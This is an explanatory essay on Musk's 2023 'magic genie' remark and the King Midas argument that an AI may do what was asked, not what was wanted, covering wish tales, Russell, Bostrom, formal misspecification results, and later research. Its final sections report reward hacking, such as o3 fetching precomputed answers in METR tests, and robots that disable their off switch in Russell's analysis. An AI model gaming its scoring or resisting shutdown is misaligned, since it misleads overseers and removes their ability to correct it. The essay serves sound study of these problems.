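# Elon Musk's "magic genie" remark about AI and the King Midas argument

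## What Musk said, and the stories behind it

On 2 November 2023, Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, compared artificial intelligence (AI) to a "magic genie" while on stage in London with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. Musk thought AI would most likely do good and bring abundance, but he said that stories about genies who can grant every wish usually end badly.

Musk's remark tends to remind people who work on AI safety of King Midas, who asked for a golden touch, got it, and found that he could no longer eat. The argument that the computer scientist Stuart Russell named after Midas is that a machine may deliver exactly what someone asked for but not what that person wanted. Musk's remark is compatible with that argument, but most of what he went on to say about the genie concerned what people would live for if their wishes came out just as they intended.

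### The evening at Lancaster House

The British government had just hosted the first AI Safety Summit, a two-day meeting with representatives of 28 countries at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. Sunak and Musk then talked for about 50 minutes, according to The London Economic, before an audience of business chiefs at Lancaster House, a government mansion in central London. Reporters sat in the back rows and could not ask questions, as one of them complained in the New Statesman. The conversation was not broadcast live, but a recording went up afterwards on X, the social network Musk owns.

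Skeptic published a transcript in June 2024 as *Are Governments Prepared to Keep AI Safe?*, and the magazine's editors describe their changes to it as minor. It cannot be the whole conversation, because it has fewer than 3,000 words and fifty minutes of talk would normally fill more than twice that. It also omits remarks that reporters in the room wrote down. The Irish News (2023), for instance, quoted Musk on humanoid robots that could "chase you anywhere" and on the need for an off switch to put them into a "safe state". A topic's absence from the transcript is therefore weak evidence that Musk never raised it.

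The genie comes up four times. Sunak began by asking Musk why he had spent a decade urging caution about AI when he had pushed so many other technologies forward. Musk answered that he had watched each generation of GPT, the language model behind ChatGPT, improve on the last, and that extending the trend led to machines far more intelligent than people. He expected the effect to be positive on the whole, with no scarcity of goods and services. Then he called the situation "somewhat of the Magic Genie problem". He said that if you have a genie that can grant all the wishes, "usually those stories don't end well", and added the proverb about being careful what you wish for.

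That is the wording in the transcript. Another version in circulation, "don't usually end well", changes the word order but not the meaning. The press versions also differ slightly. FXStreet (2023) has the same sentence as the transcript but stops at the proverb, while the transcript adds a puzzling phrase, "including wishes". Sunak did not respond to the genie remark. He moved straight on to whether governments should test AI models before companies release them. Musk replied that regulation is irritating but a game needs a referee, and Seal (2023) took his headline from that comparison, *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’*.

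Musk returned to the genie much later, when Sunak asked about jobs. He said AI would become able to do everything and there would "come a point where no job is needed", although anyone who wanted a job for personal satisfaction could have one. He did not know whether people would find that comfortable. Here he also dropped the three-wish limit that modern audiences expect of genies, saying that people would have as many wishes as they liked and that "it's both good and bad".

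In the third mention, which follows immediately, Musk explained the bad half. He said one of the challenges of the future would be how to find meaning in life with a genie that can do everything you want. The fourth mention is cheerful. Musk said the genie would be a leveller because everyone would have access to it, and that there would be a "universal high income" instead of a universal basic income (a modest regular payment from the state to everybody). Children would have an endlessly patient tutor. He recommended Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which people live in plenty alongside vastly more intelligent machines, as a picture of such a future.

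Reporters mostly included Musk's remark about jobs but did not preserve the order of the conversation. The Independent linked the genie directly to his prediction that work would end, and presented it as an embarrassment for Sunak, whose party was pressing him to get more Britons into employment. The Spectator Australia joined the promise of universal access to the remark about jobs as if Musk had said them together. In the transcript, the remark about jobs comes first and the promise comes much later, with the question of meaning in between.

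The genie image raises two worries. One is that the genie grants a wish in a way that leads to disaster. The other is that it keeps granting wishes as intended until people have nothing left that they need to do. Better engineering might help with the first, for example by building a machine that checks what a person meant before it acts. It does nothing for the second, because that problem comes from a machine that works perfectly.

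In the transcript, Musk did not say how a wish would go wrong, and he did not mention Midas or badly specified goals. DatacenterDynamics, for one, took the genie as a warning about getting our wishes wrong. That is a natural reading of "be careful what you wish for", but the proverb fits equally well with stories in which someone wishes for something foolish, or gets what they truly wanted and regrets it.

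### Do wish stories end badly?

The best-known wish tales go wrong in quite different places, and some of them do not go wrong in the end at all.

In two Greek myths, a god grants a wish exactly as worded, and harm follows because the wisher didn't think to state an obvious condition. The fullest version of the Midas story is in Ovid's *Metamorphoses*. The god Bacchus offers Midas a reward of his choice for returning his old companion Silenus, and Midas asks that whatever his body touches turn to gold. Bread then hardens in his hand, and wine turns to liquid gold in his mouth. In the nineteenth century, Nathaniel Hawthorne added the daughter who becomes a statue. In the *Homeric Hymn to Aphrodite*, the dawn goddess Eos asks Zeus to make her lover Tithonus immortal but forgets to ask for lasting youth. He ages without dying until he can no longer move his limbs, and she shuts him in a room,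 where he babbles on.

In W. W. Jacobs's 1902 short story "The Monkey's Paw", Mr White wishes on a dried paw for two hundred pounds, which leaves hardly any room for misreading. He receives that sum as compensation from the firm whose machinery has killed his son. His wife then makes him wish the son alive again, and when something starts knocking at the door in the night, he uses the third wish, apparently to send it away.

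In Goethe's ballad "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), which reworks a tale by the ancient satirist Lucian, the fault is instead that the apprentice has forgotten the word that stops his spell. He enchants a broom to carry water for a bath. The instruction is sensible, and the broom follows it properly by a method that harms nobody, but he can't make it stop. He splits the broom with an axe, and then two brooms carry water into the flooding house.

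In other tales, the magic works and the human being is the problem. In Charles Perrault's "The Ridiculous Wishes" (1693), Jupiter gives a poor woodcutter three wishes. The man absent-mindedly wishes for a sausage. His wife berates him for wasting a wish, he angrily wishes the sausage onto the end of her nose, and he has to use the last wish to remove it. A cleverer or kinder spirit would not have changed much unless it had refused to grant a wish made in anger.

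The fisherman and the jinni, from the *Arabian Nights*, is the tale with a spirit in a jar, but it is barely about wishes. The jinni has spent centuries in the jar under King Solomon's seal. At first he swore to enrich whoever freed him, and later, in some versions, to grant three wishes. By the time a fisherman opens the jar, the jinni is so angry that he has sworn to kill his rescuer, and he offers only a choice of deaths. The fisherman pretends not to believe that such a huge creature could fit into such a small jar. When the jinni climbs back in to show him, the fisherman shuts the lid.

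Aladdin, who has the most famous genie of any, fares better than the wishers in these other stories. Antoine Galland added the tale to his French *Arabian Nights* in the early eighteenth century after hearing it from a Syrian storyteller, Hanna Diyab. In Galland's text the genie of the lamp has no three-wish limit, which makes it the closest match to what Musk described. Aladdin asks for food, then treasure, then a palace, marries the sultan's daughter and ends up on the throne. His great setback comes when a magician tricks the princess into trading away the lamp, because the genie serves whoever holds it. Late in the story, an enemy in disguise leads Aladdin to ask for a roc's egg. The genie looks beyond the wording of the wish and refuses, telling Aladdin that the idea was not his own and exposing the impostor.

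These stories support Musk's "usually" less than one might expect. Only Tithonus and "The Monkey's Paw" end in a loss that nobody repairs. Bacchus takes pity on Midas and sends him to wash the gift off in the river Pactolus. The old sorcerer comes home and orders the broom back to its corner. Perrault's couple lose some dignity but otherwise finish where they began. The fisherman makes the jinni swear an oath, lets him out again and becomes rich through his help. Seven famous tales can't show how often such stories end badly, and another selection could be gloomier. But these stories share a wish that causes trouble, which is a weaker claim than saying they end badly.

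In the tales where the harm is undone, somebody is able to take the wish back, whether a forgiving god, a master who knows the word, or a wisher with one wish left. Musk's comments about an off switch, made in the part of the evening missing from the transcript, are more relevant to this than his genie remark. Unlimited wishes would make many of the old plots harmless, since a woodcutter who wastes a wish on a sausage could always wish again. They would not help someone whose first mistake is fatal, or who wishes for something that takes away the power to wish. Unlimited wishes also raise Musk's second worry, which none of these tales addresses well. A better match is "A Nice Place to Visit", a 1960 episode of the American television series *The Twilight Zone*, in which a dead thief gets everything he asks for, grows desperate with boredom, begs to leave heaven for "the other place", and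 learns that he is already in it.

### Why the endings prove little

Even if every wish tale in the count had ended in ruin, it would not follow that AI will too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, named this mistake in a short 2007 essay, "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence". Freddy Gray, in *The banality of Elon’s chat with Rishi*, remarked that the two men on stage treated science fiction as a useful guide to the future. The historian Jill Lepore discussed what technology leaders miss in their favourite stories in an interview with Kane, in *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*.

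Yudkowsky was criticizing people who bring *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* into a discussion of AI. Evidence has to depend on the facts it is about, so that different facts would have produced different evidence. A film about killer robots would be the same whether or not real robots were going to be dangerous. Yudkowsky also points out that a forecaster who does not know what will happen spreads probability over many outcomes, while a storyteller has to choose one outcome at each point in the plot, and chooses it to hold an audience. Knowing that the film is fiction doesn't help much, because people tend to start from a vivid scenario once someone mentions it and usually adjust too little, when they might otherwise have started somewhere else.

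This problem is worse in wish tales than in most fiction, because they need a wish to cause trouble. If a woodcutter wishes for a sound roof and gets one, nobody has a reason to retell the story. In "The Monkey's Paw", Jacobs makes this selection part of the plot. The holy man who enchanted the paw wanted to show that people who interfere with fate come to grief, so Jacobs has every wish on it go badly. By the same reasoning, neither the paw's disasters nor Aladdin's happy ending should change how worried we are about AI.

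Still, a tale that many generations have kept may hold some real observation about people. Perrault's couple waste their chance through haste and temper, and readers laugh because they recognise it. At most, wish tales show how people choose when choosing is suddenly easy. That has some bearing on a technology that does what people ask, but it concerns the wisher, not the machine. Musk was also speaking off the cuff, and said only that AI was "somewhat" like the genie problem. The comparison is harmless as a figure of speech for an audience of business people, but it becomes a mistake when somebody offers the tales' endings as the reason to fear AI.

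A story can legitimately point to a mechanism, but the mechanism then has to hold up without the magic. Musk's sentence about how the stories end doesn't supply a mechanism, though some of the stories do. Without the sorcery, the apprentice's broom is a process that runs until it receives a signal its user does not have, and an engineer can look for that arrangement in a real machine. In the Midas story, a powerful process pursues a stated aim from which the person stating it left out something important. Whether machines do this, and how much harm follows, has to be settled by mathematics and experiment. The jinni in the jar is a weaker example because his hostility comes from resentment over centuries of imprisonment, and anyone who expects the same hostility from an AI system would have to explain where a comparable motive comes from.

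### From the demon to better stories

Musk was reasoning from stories long before Lancaster House. In October 2014, at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he said that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". Kedmey (2014) reported the line and Musk's explanation of it in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*. In all those stories, Musk said, a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and it does not work out. He reasoned the same way in the genie remark nine years later, recalling a familiar kind of tale and how it ends. Also in 2014, he told the television channel CNBC that there had been movies about this, "like Terminator", in an interview that Shen (2017) later quoted.

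Between the two remarks, Musk's image for AI changed from a demon to a genie, and the source of the danger changed too. A demon is hostile from the start, and the summoner's mistake is to trust his own defences. A genie does what it is told, so the danger lies in what people ask for and what happens to them once they have it.

Musk also made the case without a story. Fortune (2014) reported that, a few weeks before the demon remark, he told the biographer Walter Isaacson he was worried about a machine that improves itself and has a "utility function" (the quantity it tries to maximize) that is detrimental to humanity. A utility function is at least something one could examine. Fortune, not Musk, brought up the killer computers from films.

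In August 2026 Musk and Isaacson talked again, for the first episode of the podcast *The Builders with Walter Isaacson*. Allen (2026) previewed the episode in *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit*, shortly before its release on 20 October. This time Musk was worried about the stories themselves. According to the summary in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese rendering of the episode, he was concerned that if human knowledge is full of tales in which an awakened intelligence inevitably destroys humanity, a superintelligent system may absorb that hostile logic. The remedy in the summary is to give such systems constructive expectations, through accounts of technology steadily making life better. The Colombian magazine Semana put the same proposal in its headline, *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026).

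This is a different use of fiction from the one Yudkowsky criticised. Companies train today's language models on enormous quantities of human writing, including stories about murderous computers. Those stories could be one cause of how the models behave, even if they are worthless as evidence of how machines will behave. The claim may be false, but researchers can test it by changing a model's training data.

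Musk still uses the dark versions too. QOSHE's *Musk Warns of Killer AI* (2026) reports that earlier in 2026 he evoked a "Terminator" scenario in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he helped found. In the podcast he also drew a lesson from HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. As 钛媒体's *马斯克最新访谈* renders it, HAL has orders to bring the astronauts to a mysterious monolith and to keep the monolith secret from them, and finds that he can satisfy both by bringing them there dead. Musk concludes that nobody should force an AI to lie. His version is nearly a genie story, since HAL follows both orders to the letter and violates everything the people who gave them took for granted. But in Arthur C. Clarke's novel of *2001*, HAL turns on the crew once they threaten to disconnect him, so another reader could as easily draw a lesson about off switches.

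A genie grants wishes, but by 2026 Musk doubted that a superintelligent machine would do what people asked. He told Isaacson that if digital intelligence came to exceed biological intelligence a million times over, it was hard to imagine people still controlling it, the Chinese technology site 快科技 reported in *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026). He compared humans to chimpanzees in a forest, which people mostly leave alone and don't take orders from.

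## The King Midas argument

Nine years before his genie remark at Lancaster House, Musk gave a much clearer example of what could go wrong. In the 2014 conversation with Isaacson where he worried about a machine's "utility function", he imagined a spam filter that keeps improving itself. Fortune reported that he thought such a program might decide that the best way to get rid of spam is to get rid of people, who are its source. In 2017 he used strawberries instead. In the columnist Matt Levine's retelling, which the technology publisher O'Reilly quotes on its site, an AI assigned to pick strawberries redesigns itself to pick more of them and eventually destroys civilisation to turn the Earth's whole surface into strawberry fields.

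Both machines do very well by the measure their designers chose, and neither is hostile. No spam arrives because nobody is left to send it. The designers would have hated the method, but the objective (the goal they gave the machine) measured only spam. This is Russell's King Midas problem, in which the goal is mis-specified, meaning it leaves out or misstates something its author cares about.

### From the monkey's paw to unconstrained variables

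Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), drew nearly the same moral from the wish tales long before Musk did, in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He compared a decision-making machine that cannot learn to the monkey's paw, because it is completely literal-minded. He compared one that can learn to the djinnee in the bottle, because nothing obliges it to decide as its owners would have done. He also thought that a corporation or a bureaucracy that uses people as cogs could be just as deadly as a literal-minded machine.

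Wiener seems to have dropped the distinction between the two kinds of machine by the time of *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), where he expected learning machines to be literal-minded too. If a programmer sets one to win a war game and does not include survival in the definition of victory, it will pursue victory even if that means exterminating its own side.

Between the two books, Wiener (1960) also warned, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, about machines so fast that nobody has the information to intervene before they finish. He wrote that people who use such a machine had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In his example, the owner of a bottle factory that runs for maximum output may go bankrupt, with a mountain of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

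Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" shows why it is hard to repair a bad wish by adding conditions. He imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. Its user is in a wheelchair, and his mother is inside a burning building. The pump does not understand English, so he shows it her photograph and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. The pump also avoids futures in which the user presses a regret button, but a burning beam kills him before he can reach it. Each repair prevents one bad outcome but leaves all the others possible. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

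The philosopher Nick Bostrom made "genie" a technical term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 15*, part of an online reading guide to the book, defines a genie as an AI that carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, whereas an oracle only answers questions. Bostrom calls a wish that goes wrong a "perverse instantiation". John Danaher, summarising the argument for the IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make people smile and which paralyses their faces into a permanent beam. If the programmers forbid it to touch facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. Bostrom allows that the AI may understand what its programmers meant, but its goal is not to do what they meant.

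*Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) makes the argument without magic. It considers a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when the objective depends on only *k* of them. Such a system will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those variables, the result may be terrible. Russell called this the old story of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The system need not be malicious to produce such results. The number of people alive does not appear in the spam filter's objective, so the filter will reduce that number if doing so prevents even one more spam message.

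### What has to be true

The argument depends on three premises. The first is that people leave something they care about out of the goal they give a machine. The second is that a machine that optimises strongly, searching thoroughly for whatever scores highest, sacrifices what they left out wherever it conflicts with what they put in. The third is that nobody corrects or stops the machine in time. There are serious objections to all three.

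People can state many narrow goals well enough. Wiener described draughts programs that learned to beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play. They harmed nobody, because people only wanted them to win and they could only move pieces. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) points out that a robot vacuum cleaner needs no goals, because it follows a procedure its designers expect to work. About the worst it might do is smear a kitten's mess across the living room.

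This objection is right about vacuum cleaners, but it applies less well to a machine that runs open-ended errands, such as Conn's household robot, which is told to cook a high-protein dinner, finds no meat in the house, and cooks the cat. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) compare the difficulty to writing laws without loopholes when someone would benefit from finding one. They recommend keeping an AI's expertise narrow, the scope of its actions small and its planning horizon short. They observe that the leading companies are instead trying to build agents for almost every task that humans perform.

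The argument also depends on strong optimisation, especially in the Outcome Pump example. Suppose that, without the pump, a firefighter would carry the mother out in one future in ten, and an explosion would throw her clear in one in a million. The explosion would become the more likely of the two only if the pump favoured it by more than 100,000 to 1. A weaker pump would mostly produce ordinary rescues. Harm also requires competition for resources. A strawberry picker with spare land can plant more without displacing anything else, so it does harm only when the spare land runs out. Wiener made a related point in 1964, writing that an inadequate view of human purpose had done little damage in the past because people lacked the technical means to act on it fully.

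An obvious way to keep optimisation weak is to give the AI a fixed target, such as a million paperclips, instead of asking for as many as possible. Bostrom replies that the AI could never be perfectly certain it had made a million, so it would go on making them to reduce the remaining doubt. But a machine that will do whatever it takes to reduce a tiny doubt is still maximising its confidence. Bostrom answers that an AI told to stop at 95 per cent confidence might still get there by a method no human would choose. That shows only that disaster is possible, and Danaher admits that he does not know what to make of this part of the argument.

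The remaining premise is that nobody steps in. Wiener noted that people normally get what they want by feedback. They compare the results so far with what they expected, and turn back if something looks wrong. The danger grows when the machine runs the whole loop itself and nobody can inspect it until the end. Fail-safe devices help only against dangers that their designers have already recognised. Russell sees a further obstacle to stepping in, which is that a sufficiently capable system will tend to protect its own existence and acquire resources because it needs both to complete its task. AI Impacts sets out this point beside his sentence about variables.

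Russell's answer is to build machines that are uncertain about the goal. He describes the problem as a two-player game in which the robot's only purpose is to satisfy a person, but it does not know what she wants. It learns by watching her and treats her requests as evidence of her wishes, not as definitive instructions. Conn quotes Russell's version of the Midas story, in which such a robot asks the king whether he is sure, mentions his food, drink and relatives, and suggests that he point at things and say a magic word when he wants them turned to gold.

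The same uncertainty can give a robot a reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose it thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the robot announces the plan first and she stops it whenever it would hurt her, the average rises to 6. A robot that is certain of its goal gains nothing by asking, and Conn reports that such a robot disables the switch in the analysis by Russell's team. The benefit of asking depends on the owner's judgement, though. If she approved plans by tossing a coin, asking would be worth only 1 on average, and the robot would do better to act without asking.

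Russell also likes to joke that the third wish is always to undo the first two. Boing Boing's *The (real) hard problem of AI* (2015) reported the joke from one of his lectures, and Wladawsky-Berger quotes it from a later essay, *If We Succeed*. The joke exaggerates, since the first owner of the monkey's paw used his third wish to ask for death. But it fits the tales in which a wish can be taken back, and a badly stated goal is likewise tolerable as long as the damage is reversible and the machine still takes instructions. *Superintelligence 12*, another part of the reading guide, says "We don't get a second try" after what Bostrom calls a "malignant" failure, a term he reserves for failures that involve human extinction.

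### Midas in numbers

A small example shows how a wish can be good at first and ruinous later. Midas has 100 units of effort to divide between gold, *g*, and food, *f*. His true welfare is ln *g* + ln *f*, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. He gives the machine an objective that counts only *g*. At the start, 40 units are idle.

| Gold | Food | Unused | Welfare |
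|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 40 | 6.2 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 7.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 | 4.6 |

The machine first puts the idle effort into gold without reducing food, and Midas's welfare peaks at 50/50. After that, more gold means less food. At 90/10, moving one more unit from food to gold adds roughly 1/90 to his welfare through gold and subtracts roughly 1/10 through food, so the loss is about nine times the gain. Near 95/5 his welfare is back to its starting level, and as food approaches zero it falls without limit.

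The amount of gold rises the whole time, so anyone who judged the machine by its own score would see steady progress. Someone who tested it only while there was still idle effort to use would correctly conclude that it was making Midas better off.

### When any omission is ruinous

The logarithm guarantees that Midas suffers badly, so the example alone doesn't show how general the result is. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works this out with a model in which the state of the world is a list of *L* attributes. A person's utility, meaning her true welfare, rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all increase without bound, and each has a floor below which it cannot fall. She can change the world only through a robot, which maximizes a proxy she gives it. The proxy stands in for what she really wants but counts fewer than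 *L* of the attributes.

Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the robot eventually brings the person's utility down to a given level *u* or lower. The first is that the set of feasible states of the world that give her at least *u* is compact, which here means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than *u*. The second is that some attribute missing from the proxy has a low enough floor. This holds for any *u*, however low, provided the floor is low enough for that *u*. The result does not depend on which attributes she left out or which algorithm the robot uses.

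The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among the acceptable states, those that give the person utility of at least *u*. From there, the robot can raise its score by slightly reducing an attribute missing from the proxy and using the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes. The best-scoring acceptable state is therefore never the best-scoring state overall, and a robot that keeps raising its score must eventually leave the acceptable states. Compactness is also necessary for the general result. When it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy that the robot can push to the limit while the person's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

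Changing the Midas example shows what each condition does. If Midas's welfare were simply *g* + *f*, gold would be a perfect substitute for food, and a machine that turned everything into gold would leave his welfare at 100, the maximum possible. If his welfare function were unchanged but someone locked away 20 units of food, the machine would have to stop at 80 units of gold and 20 of food. His welfare would then be 7.4, below its peak but well above its starting level.

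Diminishing returns are common outside the model, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that they are enough to satisfy the compactness condition, given some technical assumptions. They illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but put only the first two in the proxy because well-being is so hard to measure. Total utility rises, levels off and then drops, and the same happens with any other pair. The floors, meaning how low each attribute can fall, are harder to judge. Many things that people care about can get only so bad, and in those cases an imperfect goal loses some value but not all of it. Yudkowsky, whom Danaher quotes, compares a goal system that is 90 per cent right to a phone number with nine correct digits out of ten. That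 comparison is too gloomy unless a missing attribute can fall to a catastrophic level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes to the set-up help. One is to make the robot hold every unmentioned attribute constant. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain, and Midas's machine stops at 50/50 because it can't touch his food. They concede that it is hard to build a robot that leaves a large and unknown set of things unchanged.

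The other change is to let the person revise the proxy as the robot works. Without further assumptions this achieves little, because the robot might destroy a great deal of something valuable for a tiny gain, so the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately. The remedy therefore also assumes that the robot wastes nothing. The person then asks for whatever currently matters most to her per unit of resources, and changes the request as circumstances change. She is sure to gain as long as the robot changes the world slowly relative to how fast she reacts and does not stop her from changing its goal. By this rule, Midas was right to ask for gold at the start, when he had 10 units of it and 50 of food. His mistake was to make the wish permanent. If the two remedies are combined, the process converges on the best feasible state under the assumptions of both.

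### Can anyone see the turning point coming?

A person who revises the goal must know when to do so. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that for general-purpose AI, nobody can work this out in advance. The paper builds on theorems from 2024 and 2025 about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

In those theorems, the effect of optimizing a proxy depends on whether extreme values are more common in the gap between the proxy and the true goal or in the goal itself. Exam marks are a rough analogy. If marks reflect both ability and cheating, and cheating can raise a mark much further than ability can, the very highest marks go mostly to cheats. Choosing candidates by their marks then works up to a point, stops helping, and may eventually select worse people. If ability varies more widely than cheating does,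 the top marks remain informative. For an AI system trained to satisfy human preferences, Maier and colleagues think the harmful case is a plausible default, because the gap can grow along any dimension that the proxy omits. They add that training is inexact, since data, model size and computing power are limited. The finished model therefore does not quite satisfy even the objective its designers wrote down, whereas a genie grants the wish as worded.

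The proposed remedy is a principled limit on optimisation, either by stopping training early or by restricting the model's capacity. The case for a margin of safety is good, but the underlying theorems cover particular families of probability distributions, and making such a limit the default for general-purpose AI is a matter of judgement. It is also hard to set a limit a safe distance from a point that nobody can locate. Revising the goal along the way is less demanding. Midas doesn't need a formula for his welfare to notice that he is hungry, but he does need to notice before the food is gone, and many of the things people value have no signal as prompt as hunger.

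Bengio and colleagues also worry that a small ambiguity in an instruction grows as an AI gains more computing power for planning. They would rather not give the machine any goal in the world. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would explain observations and estimate probabilities without acting on its own, and could check the actions that other AI systems propose. In Bostrom's terms, it is closer to an oracle than a genie. People would still have to decide how high the risk of harm must be before it blocks an action.

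## Whether AI systems behave like the genie

A common objection to the King Midas argument is that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would know what people meant. A spam filter able to get rid of humanity would have to understand people very well, so it would surely understand that nobody wanted that. On this view, the genie is an odd combination of enormously powerful and childishly literal, and nobody is likely to build one.

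The psychologist Steven Pinker made a related point about Musk on the podcast *Geek's Guide to the Galaxy* in February 2018. He said that if Musk were serious about the threat from AI, he would stop building self-driving cars (quoted in NYU Stern's *Elon Musk Fires Back at Harvard Psychologist Steven Pinker*). Pinker added that Musk doesn't worry about his cars deciding to "make a beeline across sidewalks and parks, mowing people down". Fortune (2018) called this "deeply silly" and printed Musk's Twitter reply, which said that even Pinker did not understand the difference between narrow AI, such as a car, and general AI, which has a million times more computing power and "an open-ended utility function".

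Pinker is right about cars. Engineers think about pedestrians long before they sell a car, and they can do so because the things it might hit are mostly familiar. Musk presumably meant that nobody can list the hazards in advance for a system that might do anything. But he did not say why the system couldn't work out for itself the hazards people had missed, and a million times more computing power ought to make it better at that.

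### Understanding a wish and acting on it

Today's language models are far more general than a car, and they interpret everyday requests well. Someone who asks one for a high-protein dinner gets an ordinary recipe, not instructions for cooking the cat. This is strong evidence against the crudest version of the genie comparison, in which the machine takes every request literally.

The standard reply is Bostrom's point that an AI may understand what its programmers meant without having the goal of doing it. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also works, wrote an essay on this called "The genie knows, but doesn't care". A MIRI research agenda from 2017 compares an AI and its programmers to human beings and natural selection. People who learn that selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not start to find contraceptives abhorrent, because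 understanding the process that made them does not give them a desire to serve its purpose.

Bensinger argues that it would be too late to tell a machine to do what people mean once it is clever enough to work that out. The designers have to write this instruction into the machine at the start, when it can't yet understand it, and by the time it can, it is already pursuing something else.

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that language models had weakened part of this case. He agreed that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. But he thought MIRI had described two separate difficulties: specifying a function that ranks outcomes roughly as an ordinary person would, and getting a machine to care about it. When asked, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could already distinguish good outcomes from bad about as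 well as an average person, so the specification problem looked easier than MIRI had suggested. Barnett pointed to a 2017 talk in which MIRI's Nate Soares described the broom in Disney's *Fantasia* that causes a flood while filling a cauldron, and called it "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at that task.

Soares remembered the earlier debate differently. In a comment that Barnett quotes, he said his impression was that people had always expected an AI to be able to work out what humans valued by reading Wikipedia and watching some people, and had thought the hard part was making it care about those values. A year later, Barnett restated his claim more plainly. He wrote that around 2015, many AI safety theorists expected designers to give a general AI a fixed goal, which it would follow to a destructive extreme.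 Language models instead usually carry out instructions as the user intended.

Barnett seems right that the order of events matters. Bensinger's argument assumes that the designers must fix the machine's goal before it understands them, but a language model learns a lot about human wishes before its developers train it to be an assistant. The developers can then describe what they want in English, and even use one model to judge another's behaviour. This doesn't settle whether the finished model acts on what it understands. Barnett's word "usually" leaves that open, and experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

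### Rewarding the right thing and getting the wrong goal

Sometimes a model picks up a strange habit because its developers rewarded the wrong thing. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) recounts a harmless case that OpenAI had explained in April. To give ChatGPT more personality, OpenAI trained it with a scoring model meant to encourage a "Nerdy" persona. The scoring model gave higher marks to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the trained models learned to mention them. OpenAI then used those answers to train new models, and several versions of ChatGPT brought up goblins and gremlins far too often. This was a very small example of the King Midas problem, because the score OpenAI used was a proxy for the personality it wanted.

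A system can also learn the wrong goal even when its designers reward the right behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated agent that earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, it learned to follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and repeatedly collected penalties, although its inputs included them. Following the bot and visiting the spheres in the correct order had produced the same behaviour during training, so the correct reward did not ensure that the agent learned the intended goal.

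Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the system remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it only got stuck, which would usually have given it a score of about zero. It scored much worse when it capably followed the wrong bot.

In their language-model example, they gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked algebra problems that each included questions to the user about the values of two unknowns. When then given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it output the question "What's 6?".

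More varied training can fix the fault. Another of their agents learned in short episodes to pick up shields against monsters, and kept collecting them at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. Agents trained in longer episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved properly. This remedy works only if the designers include the relevant situation in training. Rewording the wish would not have helped, because nothing was wrong with it. The wish tales have no equivalent of this problem, because their genies don't have to learn from examples what a wish means.

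### Reward hacking in tests

Researchers use the term reward hacking when a model scores well on a measure without doing the intended task, and many call it cheating. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes its tests of OpenAI's o3 model in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Instead, it wrote code that found and returned the correct answer, which the scoring software had already computed. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

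That is fairly close to Bensinger's genie, but the match is imperfect. A model's judgement of a plan afterwards does not prove that it used the same judgement while making it. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its hacks were what the user wanted.

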